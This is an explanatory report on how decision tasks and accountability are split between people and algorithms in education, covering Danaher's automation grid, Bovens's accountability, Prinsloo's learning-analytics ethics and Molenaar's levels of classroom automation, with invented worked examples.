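# Dividing responsibility between people and algorithms in educational decisions

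## The four tasks in a decision and the four ways to divide them

Schools, universities and examination bodies make many of their decisions about students and staff with the help of algorithms, which here means step-by-step instructions that a computer follows to turn inputs into an output. Some flag students who seem likely to fail or drop out. Others score essays, report suspected cheating, calculate exam grades or assign teachers to schools. People and software usually share the work, in proportions that vary between systems. This raises the questions of who does which part of a decision and who has to answer for the result when it harms someone. Engineers, philosophers and scholars of public administration have built frameworks for both questions, mostly for fields other than education.

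For example, a first-year student does not hand in an assignment due on Friday. On Monday a person or a program records that it is missing. A person or a program then judges whether this is a one-off or a sign that the student is in trouble. Depending on that judgement, the student may get an email, a phone call or no response. At the end of the year the department may review which missed deadlines turned out to matter and change what it does next time. A tutor with a paper register can do all of this, and the software through which a university runs its courses can do nearly all of it.

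### Danaher's grid

The legal philosopher John Danaher divided decisions into these same four tasks in 2015, in a post for the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. His subject was "algocracy", or rule by algorithm, and he had tax offices and licensing agencies in view rather than schools. (Paul Prinsloo later applied the scheme to data about university students.) Danaher took the tasks from standard models of intelligence:

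- Sensing: collecting data from the outside world.
- Processing: organising the data into patterns and combining them with goals or plans, so as to reach a judgement.
- Acting: carrying the judgement out.
- Learning: changing the procedure in the light of results. This task turns the sequence into a loop.

For each task, one of four relations holds between people and algorithm. People do the task themselves (1, human-performed); people and the algorithm each do part of it (2, shared); the algorithm does it under human oversight (3, supervised); or the algorithm does it with no human input (4, automated). Crossing the tasks with the relations produces a table of sixteen cells, the four-task grid. For the missed assignment, the cells might look like this:

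| Task | 1. Human-performed | 2. Shared | 3. Supervised | 4. Automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Tutor checks a pile of scripts against the class list | Software logs online submissions; tutor adds the paper ones | Software logs everything; tutor can correct the log | Software logs everything; nobody checks |
| Processing | Tutor decides whether the student is in trouble | Software counts missed deadlines; tutor weighs the count against what she knows | Software rates the student's risk; tutor approves or rejects the rating | The software's rating stands |
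| Acting | Tutor phones the student | Software sends a reminder; tutor makes the follow-up call | Software prepares an email that the tutor can stop | Software sends the email |
| Learning | Staff review the year and change their rules | Software reports which warnings came true; staff decide what to change | Software adjusts its own formula; staff can reject the new version | Software adjusts its own formula unchecked |

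Danaher writes the result as four numbers in square brackets, always in the order sensing, processing, acting, learning. The tutor with the paper register is [1,1,1,1]. A system that logs, rates, emails and readjusts itself with nobody looking is [4,4,4,4]. At [3,3,3,3] the algorithm does everything, but people keep some chance of stepping in. Each of the four tasks has four options, so there are 4 to the power of 4, or 256, possible codes for a single kind of decision.

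The method comes from Christian List, a philosopher at the London School of Economics who had mapped voting procedures in a similar way. Two voters choosing between two options can produce four patterns of votes. A procedure assigns one of the options to each pattern, so there are 2 to the power of 4, or 16, possible procedures, including absurd ones such as "always choose A". With ten voters, the number is 2 to the power of 1,024. List then narrowed the possibilities by setting conditions that a democratic procedure should meet, for example that the outcome should reflect the majority's view. Danaher offers no such conditions for his 256 codes, so a grid code describes a system without evaluating it, and claiming that one code is worse than another requires a further argument.

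Danaher says a [1,3,1,3] system would concern him much more than a [3,1,3,1] system, although in both, people perform two of the tasks and supervise software on the other two. In a [3,1,3,1] department, software logs the submissions and sends the messages under a tutor's supervision, but the tutor decides who is in trouble and the staff decide what to change next year. The software has taken over what Danaher calls "drudge work". In a [1,3,1,3] department, the tutor takes the register by hand and phones the student, but software works out who should get a call and revises its method over time, with a person supervising it. The student deals only with people and may never suspect that a program made the judgement.

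This seems right for phone calls and reminders, but less clearly right where the action itself does the damage. Danaher's opening example is a program at the Massachusetts registry of motor vehicles that compares licence photographs and, when two faces are too alike, automatically issues a letter revoking the licences. Posting the letter is drudge work, but it takes away someone's licence, and a clerk who checked the match before the letter went out might have caught a mistake. Sensing can also matter more than it seems to. If the log omits essays handed in on paper, even the most thoughtful tutor will start from a false list.

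### What the code leaves out

Danaher offered the grid as an experiment and was frank about its weaknesses, first in the post and then at more length in a 2016 lecture, which the IEET also published. In the lecture, he explained that he wanted to improve on the way writers on automation commonly sort systems, which is by whether a human is "in the loop" (the system needs a person's input to work), "on the loop" (it can run alone, but a person can override it) or "out of the loop" (no human input or oversight). A single label for a whole system hides the different ways people can be involved at each stage. The grid shows these differences, though it is somewhat vague itself.

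The labels "shared" and "supervised" each cover many arrangements. A tutor who must approve every email before it goes out supervises the software. So does a tutor who has an hour to cancel an email, and arguably so does one who receives a monthly summary of emails already sent. All three arrangements get a 3 for acting, but they give a student very different chances of being spared a wrongly alarming email. Danaher partly concedes this when he suggests that researchers could collect all the [3,3,3,3] systems and find out whether the supervision in them is active or passive, since the code doesn't record that difference. He also grants that the tasks have no sharp boundaries between them.

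He also left the domain of the decision out of the code, but he insists that anyone judging a particular system state the domain first. The same four numbers could describe both a program that sends reminders and one that sets final grades.

The code also leaves out whether anyone can follow the algorithm's reasoning. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, an article on the political legitimacy of such systems, Danaher distinguishes interpretable algorithms, whose workings a person can put into ordinary language, from non-interpretable ones, which rest on factors too complex for that. People who supervise a non-interpretable algorithm may be poorly equipped to second-guess it, even with full authority to do so. In the lecture he proposes adding "i" or "ni" to each number, so that a supervised but uninterpretable judgement becomes 3ni. Each task then has eight possible settings instead of four, and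 the number of combinations rises to 8⁴, or 4,096. The extra letter makes the code more precise but sacrifices the simplicity that made it attractive, and he leaves it optional.

In the lecture, Danaher adds another limit of the grid, which he says he noticed only on looking back. He built the grid because he worried that people were losing their part in decisions and their understanding of them, so a grid code reveals little about bad data, biased data or harmful results. For example, a department coded [1,1,1,1] can still be prejudiced in all four tasks.

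### Older scales of automation

Engineers had been working on the same problem for decades. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) examines how an operator and a computer should divide the work of controlling remote vehicles that search for and handle objects under water. It introduced a famous ten-level scale, which runs from a person doing everything to the computer deciding and acting without regard to the person. The middle levels are the most relevant to a tutor who receives many alerts. At level 5 the computer acts only if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto, and at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. Danaher's label "supervised" covers all three, so the older scale makes finer distinctions here.

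Its weakness is that it has only one dimension, as does the scale the car industry later adopted for driving. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, let the level differ by stage (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out). A system could then be highly automated in gathering information and barely automated in choosing what to do about it. This model contained most of Danaher's idea fifteen years earlier. In his lecture, Danaher remarks that the stages legal scholars had found in data-driven decisions (collecting data, analysing them and using them) closely match those in writing on automation, and he then sets out his own four. His grid differs from the 2000 model in two ways that matter for schools. The 2000 model separates analysis from choice, but Danaher puts both under processing,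 so "this student has a 70 per cent chance of failing" and "this student should see an adviser" share a cell in his grid. He also adds learning, which is not among the 2000 model's four stages.

None of these scales shows that a middle setting is a safe compromise. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, an experiment with a fast-changing control task, people and the system did significantly worse when they generated options jointly than when either generated them alone. A tutor's work is very different from a control task, so the finding may not carry over, but it is a reason not to assume that a 2 is better than a 1 or a 4.

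### Doing a task and answering for it

A grid code records task responsibility, the job of carrying out part of a decision. This differs from accountability, which is the duty to explain a decision to someone entitled to ask and to bear the consequences if it was wrong. English speakers often don't separate the two clearly, and several languages, including French, German and Spanish, have no exact equivalent for the distinction.

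Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) gives the account of accountability that fits best here. Bovens was writing about the European Union, where critics complained of "accountability deficits" without agreeing on what would count as one. He says the word has become a dustbin for good intentions, and narrows it to a relation between an actor, which may be a person or an organisation, and a forum, such as a superior, a journalist, a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

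Suppose the student with the missing assignment had a bereavement, nobody contacted her, and she failed the year. She complains to the head of department. The tutor is the actor and the head is the forum. The tutor has to explain what happened and why, and the head can question her further. The head can then find that the tutor did nothing wrong, reprimand her, or order that the student be allowed to resit. If the tutor could refuse to reply, or if her answers could have no consequences, Bovens would not call it accountability. For him, consequences must be possible, but they need not follow in every case. They can be informal, such as public embarrassment, and another body may impose them. In many countries, ombudsmen cannot formally punish anyone but still get people redress.

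Transparency and consultation, which institutions like to offer, fall outside Bovens's definition of accountability. A university that publishes the formula behind its risk ratings makes accountability easier, because a forum can then examine the formula, but publication alone obliges nobody to examine or defend it. Asking students what they think of a system before it starts may well improve the system, but accountability in Bovens's sense concerns what an actor has already done.

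### The rule that accountability follows the task

The obvious way to join the two ideas is to hold whoever carried out a part of the decision accountable for that part. Filling in the code in the grid would then also identify the accountable people.

This rule works for tasks that people perform. If the tutor judged that the student was fine, the tutor explains that judgment, and after her the department that employs her does. When a task is shared, the tutor explains her part, and whoever built the software or set it up explains the software's part. That requires the two parts to be clearly separable. If the software counted missed deadlines and the tutor weighed the count, the student can't tell a wrong count from a poor weighing, and each party can blame the other.

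Under the rule, the supervisor is accountable for a supervised task because she made the output hers by letting it through. For an automated task, the rule makes the algorithm accountable, but a program cannot fill that role. It can print out reasons, but it cannot have an obligation to give them to anyone, and it loses nothing if the head of department rejects them. Accountability has to pass to a person or organisation behind the program, either the company that developed it or the university that chose to run it, and the rule does not determine which.

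So the rule already needs repair at 4. Two objections go further, and they pull in opposite directions.

Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that for some machines there is nobody we can fairly hold responsible. We traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible, which he says presupposes that they could have predicted its behaviour. When a machine goes on learning while in use, they cannot do so even in principle, and he concludes that it would be unjust to hold them morally responsible or liable. Society can give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or live with a responsibility gap, where a harm occurs but no person had enough knowledge and control to be fairly blamed. He argues that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* restates the argument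 more generally: as technologies grow more complex and people can intervene in them less, it becomes less reasonable to hold people responsible for them.

The pure form of Matthias's argument applies where learning is a 3 or a 4 in the grid. For example, risk-rating software that readjusts its formula every term might come to treat late-night logins as a good sign, so that a student who is not sleeping gets a reassuring score. The company did not choose that pattern, and the tutor could not see it. The argument applies much less to a fixed formula that the university wrote in advance, because somebody chose every part of it.

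Some philosophers reply that AI produces an abundance of responsible people rather than a gap, because so many agents contribute to any one harm. A more modest reply is that someone can be accountable for a mistake without being to blame for it. The university may owe the student an explanation and a second chance even if no employee could have foreseen the mistake, simply because the university decided to rely on software that it could not predict. On that view, Matthias has shown that it may be unfair to blame anyone for the particular error, but not that no one should have to put it right.

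The other objection is that the rule will often identify the wrong person. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studied accidents in automated systems, coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone deforms in a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator takes the blame for a failure over which she had little control, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its suppliers.

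The working conditions that produce such people existed before the phrase did. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) observed that automation was creating jobs that gave operators "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". In an office, the trouble may instead be too much to do. For example, a tutor with other classes to teach might open her screen on Monday to 300 risk ratings, each with an "approve" button and none with a reason. The code for processing is 3, and under the simple rule she is accountable for every rating. If one goes wrong, she could in theory have rejected it, but she had only a few seconds and nothing to judge it by.

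The two problems can also occur in the same case. When nobody had enough control to be fairly blamed, a complaint still has to go to someone, and the person whose name is on the approval is the easiest to find.

Neither objection makes the grid useless, but both show that a code cannot by itself tell anyone who should answer for a decision. For any real system, three questions have to be put separately:

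1. Who did the task? The grid code is a first answer, provided that the domain and the actual arrangement behind each 2 or 3 go with it.
2. Who could have seen and changed the result? Seeing requires information, time and an output that a person can understand. Changing it requires authority.
3. Who had to explain the result and repair it? This is Bovens's relation, so the answer should name a forum as well as an actor, and say what the forum could make the actor do.

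For the tutor with 300 ratings, the answers differ. Software did the processing. The company's engineers and whichever administrator set the alert threshold were best placed to see a fault in the ratings and change them, but the student's complaint went to the tutor.

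## Prinsloo's grid for decisions about university students

Paul Prinsloo, who brought Danaher's grid into higher education, adds a reason to prefer one code to another, which the grid lacks. He argues that a university owes its students care, and that in a very large course its staff can hardly provide that care without help from software. Prinsloo is a research professor at the University of South Africa (Unisa), a distance-learning university. In the interview *In the Postdigital Age, We Are All Flesh Electric*, he told David Lim that he began there in 1995 as a student adviser and tutor in a regional office. *Big(ger) Data as Better Data in Open Distance Learning* (Prinsloo, Archer and colleagues, 2015) counts Unisa, which then had more than 360,000 students, among the world's "mega" distance institutions.

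Prinsloo's field is learning analytics, which collects and analyzes data about students to understand and support their learning. He first used the grid to examine how universities watch their students, and then to ask what a university should do about students who stop engaging.

### Seven dimensions of surveillance

Prinsloo (2017), in *Fleeing from Frankenstein's monster and meeting Kafka on the way*, maps seven dimensions of student surveillance, taken from Knox's (2010) typology, onto the four tasks and four relations. The title describes a dilemma in which a university that flees a technology it fears may get lost in ethical questions about what people and machines should each do. The examples below are illustrative and do not come from Prinsloo.

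- Automation: how much of the watching a machine does. A tutor can notice who is missing from a seminar, or the course website can log every visit.
- Visibility: whether students can tell that someone is watching and what the record contains. Students who sign a register know about it, but they may not know that an e-book platform times their reading.
- Directionality: who watches whom, and with how much power. A lecturer can look up when a student last logged in, while the student usually can't look up who has opened her file.
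- Assemblage: the joining of separate records into one profile, as when a university combines library loans, card swipes and home addresses.
- Temporality: whether the watching concerns the past, the present or the future. Last year's marks describe the past, and an estimate that a student will drop out is about something that hasn't happened.
- Sorting: the division of students into groups that the university then treats differently, such as green, amber and red.
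- Structuring: the use of data to shape what a student can do next. A "red" student might find that the enrolment page no longer offers her an advanced module.

This report, not Prinsloo, matches these definitions to the grid. Automation is the easiest to place, because the four relations already measure it. Assemblage belongs mainly to sensing. Sorting belongs to processing, and so does temporality once a university moves from recording what students did to predicting what they will do. Structuring is a form of acting, but it also affects learning. If red students never take the advanced module, the university can't find out which of them would have passed it, and there will be no evidence against the rule to use in next year's software.

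The grid covers only how work is split between people and an algorithm, so it has no cell for visibility or directionality, which depend on what the student herself can see and do. For example, a [1,1,1,1] department can watch its students in secret, while a [4,4,4,4] system can show every student her full record.

### The argument from the duty of care

In *Tracking (un)belonging*, Prinsloo (2019) discusses students who disengage from distance courses. He starts from dropout research that goes back to William Spady and Vincent Tinto in the 1970s. They drew on the sociologist Émile Durkheim's idea of anomie, the sense of not belonging that follows when relations between a person and a community break down. Students who feel this way are more likely to fail or leave. Prinsloo reports criticisms that these models put too much of the burden of fitting in on the student and treat North Atlantic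 conditions as universal, but he still regards belonging as one factor among several.

In a distance course there is no empty chair to notice. The signs are a first assignment that never arrives, or a student who doesn't log in during the early weeks. Either might mean serious trouble, or only that she is busy with her job. Prinsloo's argument for bringing in algorithms runs roughly as follows:

1. A university has a fiduciary duty of care, meaning the duty of a body to which people have entrusted their interests. It must take the steps within its control to help students who show signs of dropping away.
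2. It can't help students whom nobody notices.
3. In very large courses, staff can't notice all of these students, let alone find out what is wrong and respond.
4. Algorithms can do some of the noticing and responding.

Prinsloo concludes that universities should seriously consider handing some tasks over to algorithms, though he calls his framework tentative. In his simplest case, an algorithm notices a missing assignment and alerts the educator, who decides what to do and then phones or writes to the student. In a larger course, the algorithm also sorts the students, within limits that people have set, and sends each of them a personalised email offering support. The right combination depends on the available data, the number of students per staff member and how the course assesses them. His version of the table has "Yes or no?" in all sixteen cells, so it is more useful as a checklist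 for planning a system than for classifying a finished one.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, though people will disagree about how far the duty extends. The third matters most to the argument, and whether it is true depends on how many staff there are.

### An invented course of 10,000 students

All the numbers in this example are invented. A distance course has 10,000 students and 20 tutors, so each tutor looks after 500 students. One week, every student has an assignment due on Friday, and 800 don't hand it in. Each tutor has six hours a week for following up, or 120 hours in total across the course.

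Under [1,1,1,1], the tutors check submissions against the class list at 18 seconds a student. They spend three minutes on the file of each student who hasn't submitted, decide that 400 students need a call and allow 15 minutes per call. For the learning stage, all 20 tutors meet for half an hour.

Under [3,2,1,1], software lists the students who missed the assignment, and a tutor spends two hours checking the list. The software then sets aside 500 students who have missed only this assignment and have logged in during the past week. Tutors read the other 300 files, call 200 of those students and hold the same meeting.

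Under [4,4,4,4], the software draws up the list, applies the same rule, emails the 300 and adjusts the rule according to who submits work the following week.

| Staff hours per week | [1,1,1,1] | [3,2,1,1] | [4,4,4,4] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 50 | 2 | 0 |
| Processing | 40 | 15 | 0 |
| Acting | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Learning | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 200 | 77 | 0 |
| Students contacted | 400 by phone | 200 by phone | 300 by email |

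The fully human version needs 200 hours, and the tutors have 120. Counting, reading and meeting take 100 of the 120 hours, which leaves time for 80 calls. The other 320 students the tutors meant to phone get no call. This supports Prinsloo's case, because a university that insists on people doing every task may speak to fewer students.

An advantage of [1,1,1,1] is that a person reads every file and may remember that a student's father is ill. But tutors who work through separate groups of 500 will struggle to see what is happening across the course. If 100 of the 800 missed the deadline because the network failed in one province, each tutor sees about five of them and may treat them as separate problems. A count for the whole course would show the cluster at once.

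The [3,2,1,1] version leaves 43 hours of the budget unused, but part of the saving is misleading. The hours for acting fall from 100 to 50 because tutors call half as many students, not because software makes any of the calls. Tutors who read all 800 files would have called 400 students. Now they call 200, so the other 200 must be among the 500 whose files nobody opens. One of them may be logging in every night because she can't follow the material, but the rule treats her recent login as a sign that she is fine.

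The tutors would do better with [3,1,1,1], where the software only draws up the list. Checking the list, reading all 800 files and meeting would take 52 hours, leaving 68 hours, enough for 272 calls. Most of the benefit in this course comes from letting software do the counting, and giving it part of the judgement as well makes the result worse. This assumes that each file takes three minutes to read. At ten minutes per file, reading all 800 would take 133 hours, more than the tutors have, and they could hardly avoid letting software do some of the sorting.

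Under [4,4,4,4], the university contacts 300 students the same evening without using any tutor time, provided that nobody writes back. If one in five replies and each reply takes a tutor 15 minutes, the course needs another 15 hours of tutor time a week, which the code doesn't account for. A university that didn't plan for those hours would be inviting students to ask for help and then not answering.

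Staff also stop noticing errors in the list, such as paper scripts that nobody has entered. Prinsloo points out that many distance institutions, especially in emerging economies, still work mainly offline, so there could be many of these errors. A tutor has two hours in which she might catch them under [3,2,1,1], but nobody checks the list under [4,4,4,4].

The automated learning is the most worrying part. Suppose 180 of the 300 students hand in their next assignment. The software records a 60 per cent success rate, although the same 180 might have handed it in without any email. The effect of the emails could only be measured by comparing these students with similar students who got no message. And if the software revises its rule to raise the success rate, it may stop emailing students with poor internet connections because they rarely respond, even though they are among the silent students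 for whom Prinsloo wanted such a system.

Prinsloo's third premise is that in courses with large enrolments, working out why students have gone quiet and responding to them is "almost humanly impossible". In the example, the tutors are 80 hours a week short, which two more full-time staff would cover. If Unisa's 360,000 students each took one such course, the fully human version would need 7,200 hours a week, or 180 people working 40 hours each, and most students take more than one course. "Impossible" therefore means something closer to "unaffordable". For a university with little money, the kind Prinsloo has in mind, that may be just as firm a limit. But the budget is still set by people, who are probably not the tutors who have to work within it.

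### Who is missing from the grid

Suppose one of the 500 students whom the software set aside fails the course and complains. Her tutor can truthfully say that she never saw the student's file. An administrator chose the rule about recent logins. The software company decided what counts as a login, which might include a phone app refreshing in the background. Managers gave tutors six hours a week. As with the tutor's 300 risk ratings, the code doesn't show who made these decisions.

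The grid's omission of the supplier matters because the university may be unable to examine or change what the supplier has built. Prinsloo told Lim that teachers increasingly work in "rooms" on platforms that their institutions neither designed nor own, and that the people who run these platforms may mainly want to profit from teaching. Because the grid treats "the algorithm" as a single party, a formula written by the university's own statisticians and a commercial product whose workings are secret can receive the same code in the grid. Yet the university could correct the formula within a day and might have to negotiate for months to change the product.

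The grid separates people from algorithms but not staff from students, so it doesn't show whether the student took part. Processing gets a 1 whether a tutor reads the file and decides alone that the student is in trouble or phones and asks her. For Prinsloo this difference is central. He warns against assuming what a missed assignment means and treats it as "an invitation to a conversation", in which the university can check its guess and offer support.

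This doesn't fit well with the order of the tasks in the grid, where contact with the student normally comes under acting, after a person or an algorithm has reached a judgement. In Prinsloo's view, at least part of that judgement has to wait for the student's answer. The grid would give the same code to an email that begins "You are at risk of failing" and one that begins "We noticed your assignment didn't arrive; is everything all right?", but only the second leaves the judgement open. Even then, she may never reply, since a student who has stopped logging in may also have stopped reading her email. Someone would still have to decide whether to phone her, and whether at some point to stop contacting her.

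### Prinsloo's answer: an ethics of care

Prinsloo answers such worries with the ethics of care, an approach in moral philosophy that starts from the needs of particular people and the responsibilities that arise in relationships, rather than from general rules. His 2017 article closes with recommendations based on this approach. The questions he wants universities to ask, as Lim quotes them, include what data students can see about their own learning, what the university knows that would help students plan their time, and what further data it needs to teach and support them better. He also wants universities to settle who will have access to the data and on what conditions.

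In the invented course, this could mean showing each student her own entry. She might see that the system has not referred her to a tutor because she has missed only one assignment and logged in on Tuesday. The student who logs in every night because she is lost could then say so. This would help her more than a change of code, because she could correct a judgement that no member of staff was going to review.

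Prinsloo says students have a right to know which systems collect their data, how those systems categorise them, who or what has access, and for what purpose. He also argues that an ethics of care must cover the decision not to use data. A university that ignores evidence it holds of a student's trouble has made a choice that may hurt her. This is his best answer to critics who think switching the software off is the safe option.

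The same argument sets no limit on monitoring. If the duty to notice trouble justifies logging visits to the course website, it seems to justify recording students' locations and reading their messages too, since these might reveal trouble sooner. Prinsloo recognizes this danger. Much of his work with Sharon Slade, a researcher at the Open University in Britain, concerns the tension between a university's duty to support students and their privacy. He describes a spectrum that runs from systems acting unsupervised, through systems that leave people with the final responsibility to act, to not using such systems at all. But the spectrum includes no test for choosing a point on it, and a university could appeal to care to justify either end.

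Prinsloo's more practical reason for caution is that universities misread their data. They assume that digital records give a true and complete picture of a student's progress, and that staff know what each item means. They also treat categories such as gender, home language and postcode as stable and unconnected. For example, universities use a student's home address as a rough guide to income, but it doesn't show how many people share her room or whether she has anywhere quiet to work. Software that rates her by her address will miss this, and so will a tutor who only reads the rating. That is a reason to ask the student, whatever number processing has in the grid.

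Prinsloo's 2019 paper also sets conditions for using algorithms, which he takes largely from a blog post by Matt Crosslin. The people who design and use a system should know the history of educational research and theories of learning. They should take account of structural inequalities and technology's role in them, be honest about the limits and biases of learning analytics, and work in teams from several disciplines. The last condition is "algorithmic transparency and accountability". Prinsloo adds an idea from the sociologist Bruno Latour, that people should care for their technologies as they do for their children, which means continuing to correct them after they go wrong.

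These conditions would probably lead to better systems. A team that included an experienced distance tutor might have thrown out the rule about recent logins before it did any harm. But most of the conditions govern how the university builds and maintains a system, and the one that mentions accountability doesn't specify who must explain a decision or who can demand an explanation. A student could fail a course that met every other condition and still not know where to complain.

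Prinsloo told Lim that universities often leave teachers and students out of discussions about introducing learning analytics, and that many teachers feel they have no capacity to act on what the dashboards show. He says learning analytics can't improve teaching unless responsibility for responding is built into the whole system. For the invented course, this implies that before switching anything on, the university could check whether someone has set aside time to read and decide on every file the software sends to a tutor.

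Prinsloo's advice about software suppliers is less helpful. Where a university doesn't own its platform, he suggests that care may come to resemble "an ethics of resistance, disobedience, and activism", with teachers working around the software's limits and challenging the language it brings. This may be realistic advice for a lecturer who had no say in the contract. But it puts the risk of defying the system on the person with the least power over it, and it leaves out the managers who signed the contract.

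The 2019 paper is conceptual and reports no trial of the grid at a university. Prinsloo's influence on university policy is easier to see in the University of Cape Town's draft *Ethical Framework for Evaluation and Research Involving Student Data* (2023), which credits his separate guidelines on the ethical use of student data as a source of support. The draft sets out roles from South Africa's data-protection law that supply some of what the grid lacks. A responsible party decides why and how to use the data, an operator processes them for that party, an information officer ensures that the institution complies with the law, and the data subject is the person the data describe.

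In the invented course, the university would be the responsible party, the software company the operator and the student the data subject, so she would at least know which organisation to write to about her record. But the University of Cape Town draft covers evaluation and research, not the daily handling of individual students, and it treats accountability mainly as meeting ethical and legal conditions at each stage of a project. A university could meet all of those conditions without phoning the student, and her complaint is that nobody phoned.

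## Levels of automation for classroom software

A classroom teacher is present while pupils use the software, so a struggling pupil should be easier to reach than a silent student on a distance course. Whether the teacher reaches the pupil in time depends on how much of the lesson she has handed to the software and whether she finds out that it isn't helping. Inge Molenaar, who studies education and artificial intelligence at Radboud University in the Netherlands, adapted the car industry's scale for self-driving cars to describe six ways of dividing a lesson between teacher and software. She presented them in the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021) and returned to them in the *European Journal of Education* in 2022.

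### Molenaar's six levels

Molenaar separates control of the lesson (organising what pupils do) from monitoring (watching whether the software does its part properly). As the level of automation rises, the teacher gives up some control first and stops monitoring only near the top level.

| Level | Who controls | Who monitors | When control returns to the teacher | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Full teacher control | Teacher | Teacher | She never gave it up | A lesson in which software organises nothing |
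| 1. Teacher assistance | Teacher | Teacher | She never gave it up | A dashboard of pupils' progress |
| 2. Partial automation | Teacher, apart from particular tasks she hands over | Teacher, fully | When she takes a task back | Snappet |
| 3. Conditional automation | Software, over a wide set of tasks | Teacher, with alerts from the software | When the software alerts her | Cognitive Tutor |
| 4. High automation | Software, within one subject | Normally nobody | In rare, specialised cases | MathSpring |
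| 5. Full automation | Software, across subjects | Nobody | Never | None yet in schools |

A dashboard at level 1 might show which pupils got yesterday's questions wrong, and the teacher decides who needs another explanation. Snappet goes further by choosing maths and language problems to suit each pupil and giving immediate feedback. The teacher follows their progress on a dashboard and spends the time saved on pupils who need more help. Molenaar reports that 2,800 Dutch primary schools, 45 per cent of the total, used Snappet. The studies she cites found that its users did better in maths after six months and after a year than pupils taught with similar paper-based methods, but results over several years were mixed.

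Cognitive Tutor (or MATHia), an American maths program with about 600,000 pupils, selects problems and comments on each step of a pupil's working. At level 4, MathSpring helps pupils choose their own learning goals and provides the teaching, practice and feedback to reach them, without the teacher needing to watch. Molenaar says such programs are uncommon and cover only part of a curriculum. Her only example for level 5 is Alelo, a language-learning product that might develop in that direction. When she wrote, level 1 was the norm in OECD countries.

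### Detect, diagnose and act

To adapt to pupils, software has to detect what they do, diagnose what they know and act on the diagnosis. When a pupil is learning to solve equations with Cognitive Tutor, for example, the program logs each step of his working. It then diagnoses what he knows using a method called Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, which keeps a running probability that he knows a skill. The method allows for slips, where a pupil who knows the skill gets a step wrong, and for guesses, where a pupil who doesn't know it gets the step right.

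Call the current probability P, the chance of a slip s and the chance of a guess g. After a correct step, the new probability is

P(1 − s) / [P(1 − s) + (1 − P)g]

and after a wrong step it is

Ps / [Ps + (1 − P)(1 − g)].

The program then closes part of the remaining gap between P and 100 per cent, because Leo may have learned something from the step itself. Suppose P starts at 40 per cent, slips happen 10 per cent of the time and guesses 20 per cent, and each step closes a tenth of the gap. A correct step raises P to about 78 per cent, and a wrong one next lowers it to about 37. If Leo keeps getting every other step right, P moves between roughly these values and stays well below the 95 per cent that such programs commonly require before they move a pupil on.

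The program can detect that Leo is stuck, and the type of error may also show whether he is reversing digits or has misunderstood a rule. But the program cannot detect that he slept badly, or that he has stopped trying because the boy next to him finished an hour ago.

Molenaar considers acting the hardest of the three, because there are endless possible responses to a diagnosis and little evidence about which works best when. Her definition of acting includes deciding that Leo should see a worked example, a step that Danaher's grid counts as processing. A school that promises "teachers do the acting" could therefore mean that teachers choose the response, or only that they deliver it.

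Her sequence also has no step for learning, Danaher's fourth task. Someone at the company will decide whether 20 per cent was a sensible allowance for guessing, and that decision will change the program next year's pupils use.

### Handing a pupil back to the teacher

At level 3, the software must detect conditions in which it doesn't work well and alert the teacher. Molenaar expects the teacher to keep monitoring too, but much of the value of an alert is that the teacher can attend to other things until it comes. How much a teacher may rely on these alerts greatly affects what the teacher can fairly be held responsible for if something goes wrong.

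Suppose a pupil named Leo works through twelve problems without progress and the program sends an alert to his teacher's tablet. The software company probably chose the limit of twelve, and it should be able to explain why. A limit of six would alert the teacher sooner but also produce more alerts. If twelve of her 28 pupils set one off in a 50-minute lesson and each needs five minutes of help, she needs an hour. A school that can adjust the limit shares the duty to explain it.

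If the teacher walks over, she may see at once that Leo subtracts from only one side of the equation. The decision is then hers, because she has the information, time and authority to change what he does next. She may still choose badly. *A Conceptual Framework for Human–AI Hybrid Adaptivity in Education* (Holstein, Aleven and Rummel, 2020) reports that teachers often move slower pupils ahead manually to keep the class on schedule, sometimes knowing that it may harm their learning. If Leo's teacher moves him ahead because there is a test on Thursday, she has to explain that decision, and so does whoever scheduled the test.

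Now suppose the alert arrives while she is helping someone else, and it disappears when the lesson ends. Leo fails the test and his parents complain to the head. The teacher owes an explanation, because the log shows that the program called her, but "I was with another child" may be a complete one. The car analogy is misleading here because a driver who misses a request to take the wheel may have seconds before a crash, whereas Leo's difficulty will still be there tomorrow. The program could therefore keep the alert open until someone deals with it, or pass it to a classroom assistant. The company and the school are answerable for a design that deletes unanswered alerts at the end of the lesson.

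Leo is worst off when no alert comes. He copies his neighbour's answers, the estimate climbs to 95 per cent and the program moves him on to a topic he can't follow, while the teacher's screen shows a pupil doing well. If the school told her to rely on alerts, it can hardly hold her accountable for missing a problem that the program reported as success. If it told her to keep watching all 28 pupils, she had some chance of seeing him copy, but the program then saves her less work than the school may have hoped.

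Molenaar asks readers how long they would keep monitoring a fully automated car. She is asking about trust, which she thinks teachers will gain if they move up the levels gradually. But a teacher might also stop checking the software, as a driver might stop monitoring the car. After a term of accurate alerts, the teacher may take the absence of an alert as proof that every student is fine. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

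### Help in both directions

At Molenaar's level 3, the software decides when to hand a pupil back to the teacher. Holstein and his co-authors start from four ways a teacher and a program can help each other. Each can inform the other's goals, extend what the other perceives, extend what the other can do, and improve the other's decisions. This help can improve the current lesson, or the teacher or program can learn from it and do better in future.

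One of their examples is Lumilo, a pair of smart glasses that shows the teacher during a lesson which pupils the AI tutor may be poorly suited to help and which need her own assessment. This is close to Molenaar's alert. A less familiar idea is that people can also help the software. A teacher or parent might record that a pupil has difficulties at home, so that the program stops treating a bad week as a sign of lost knowledge. Teachers might also correct the program's wrong interpretations or write hints for it to use.

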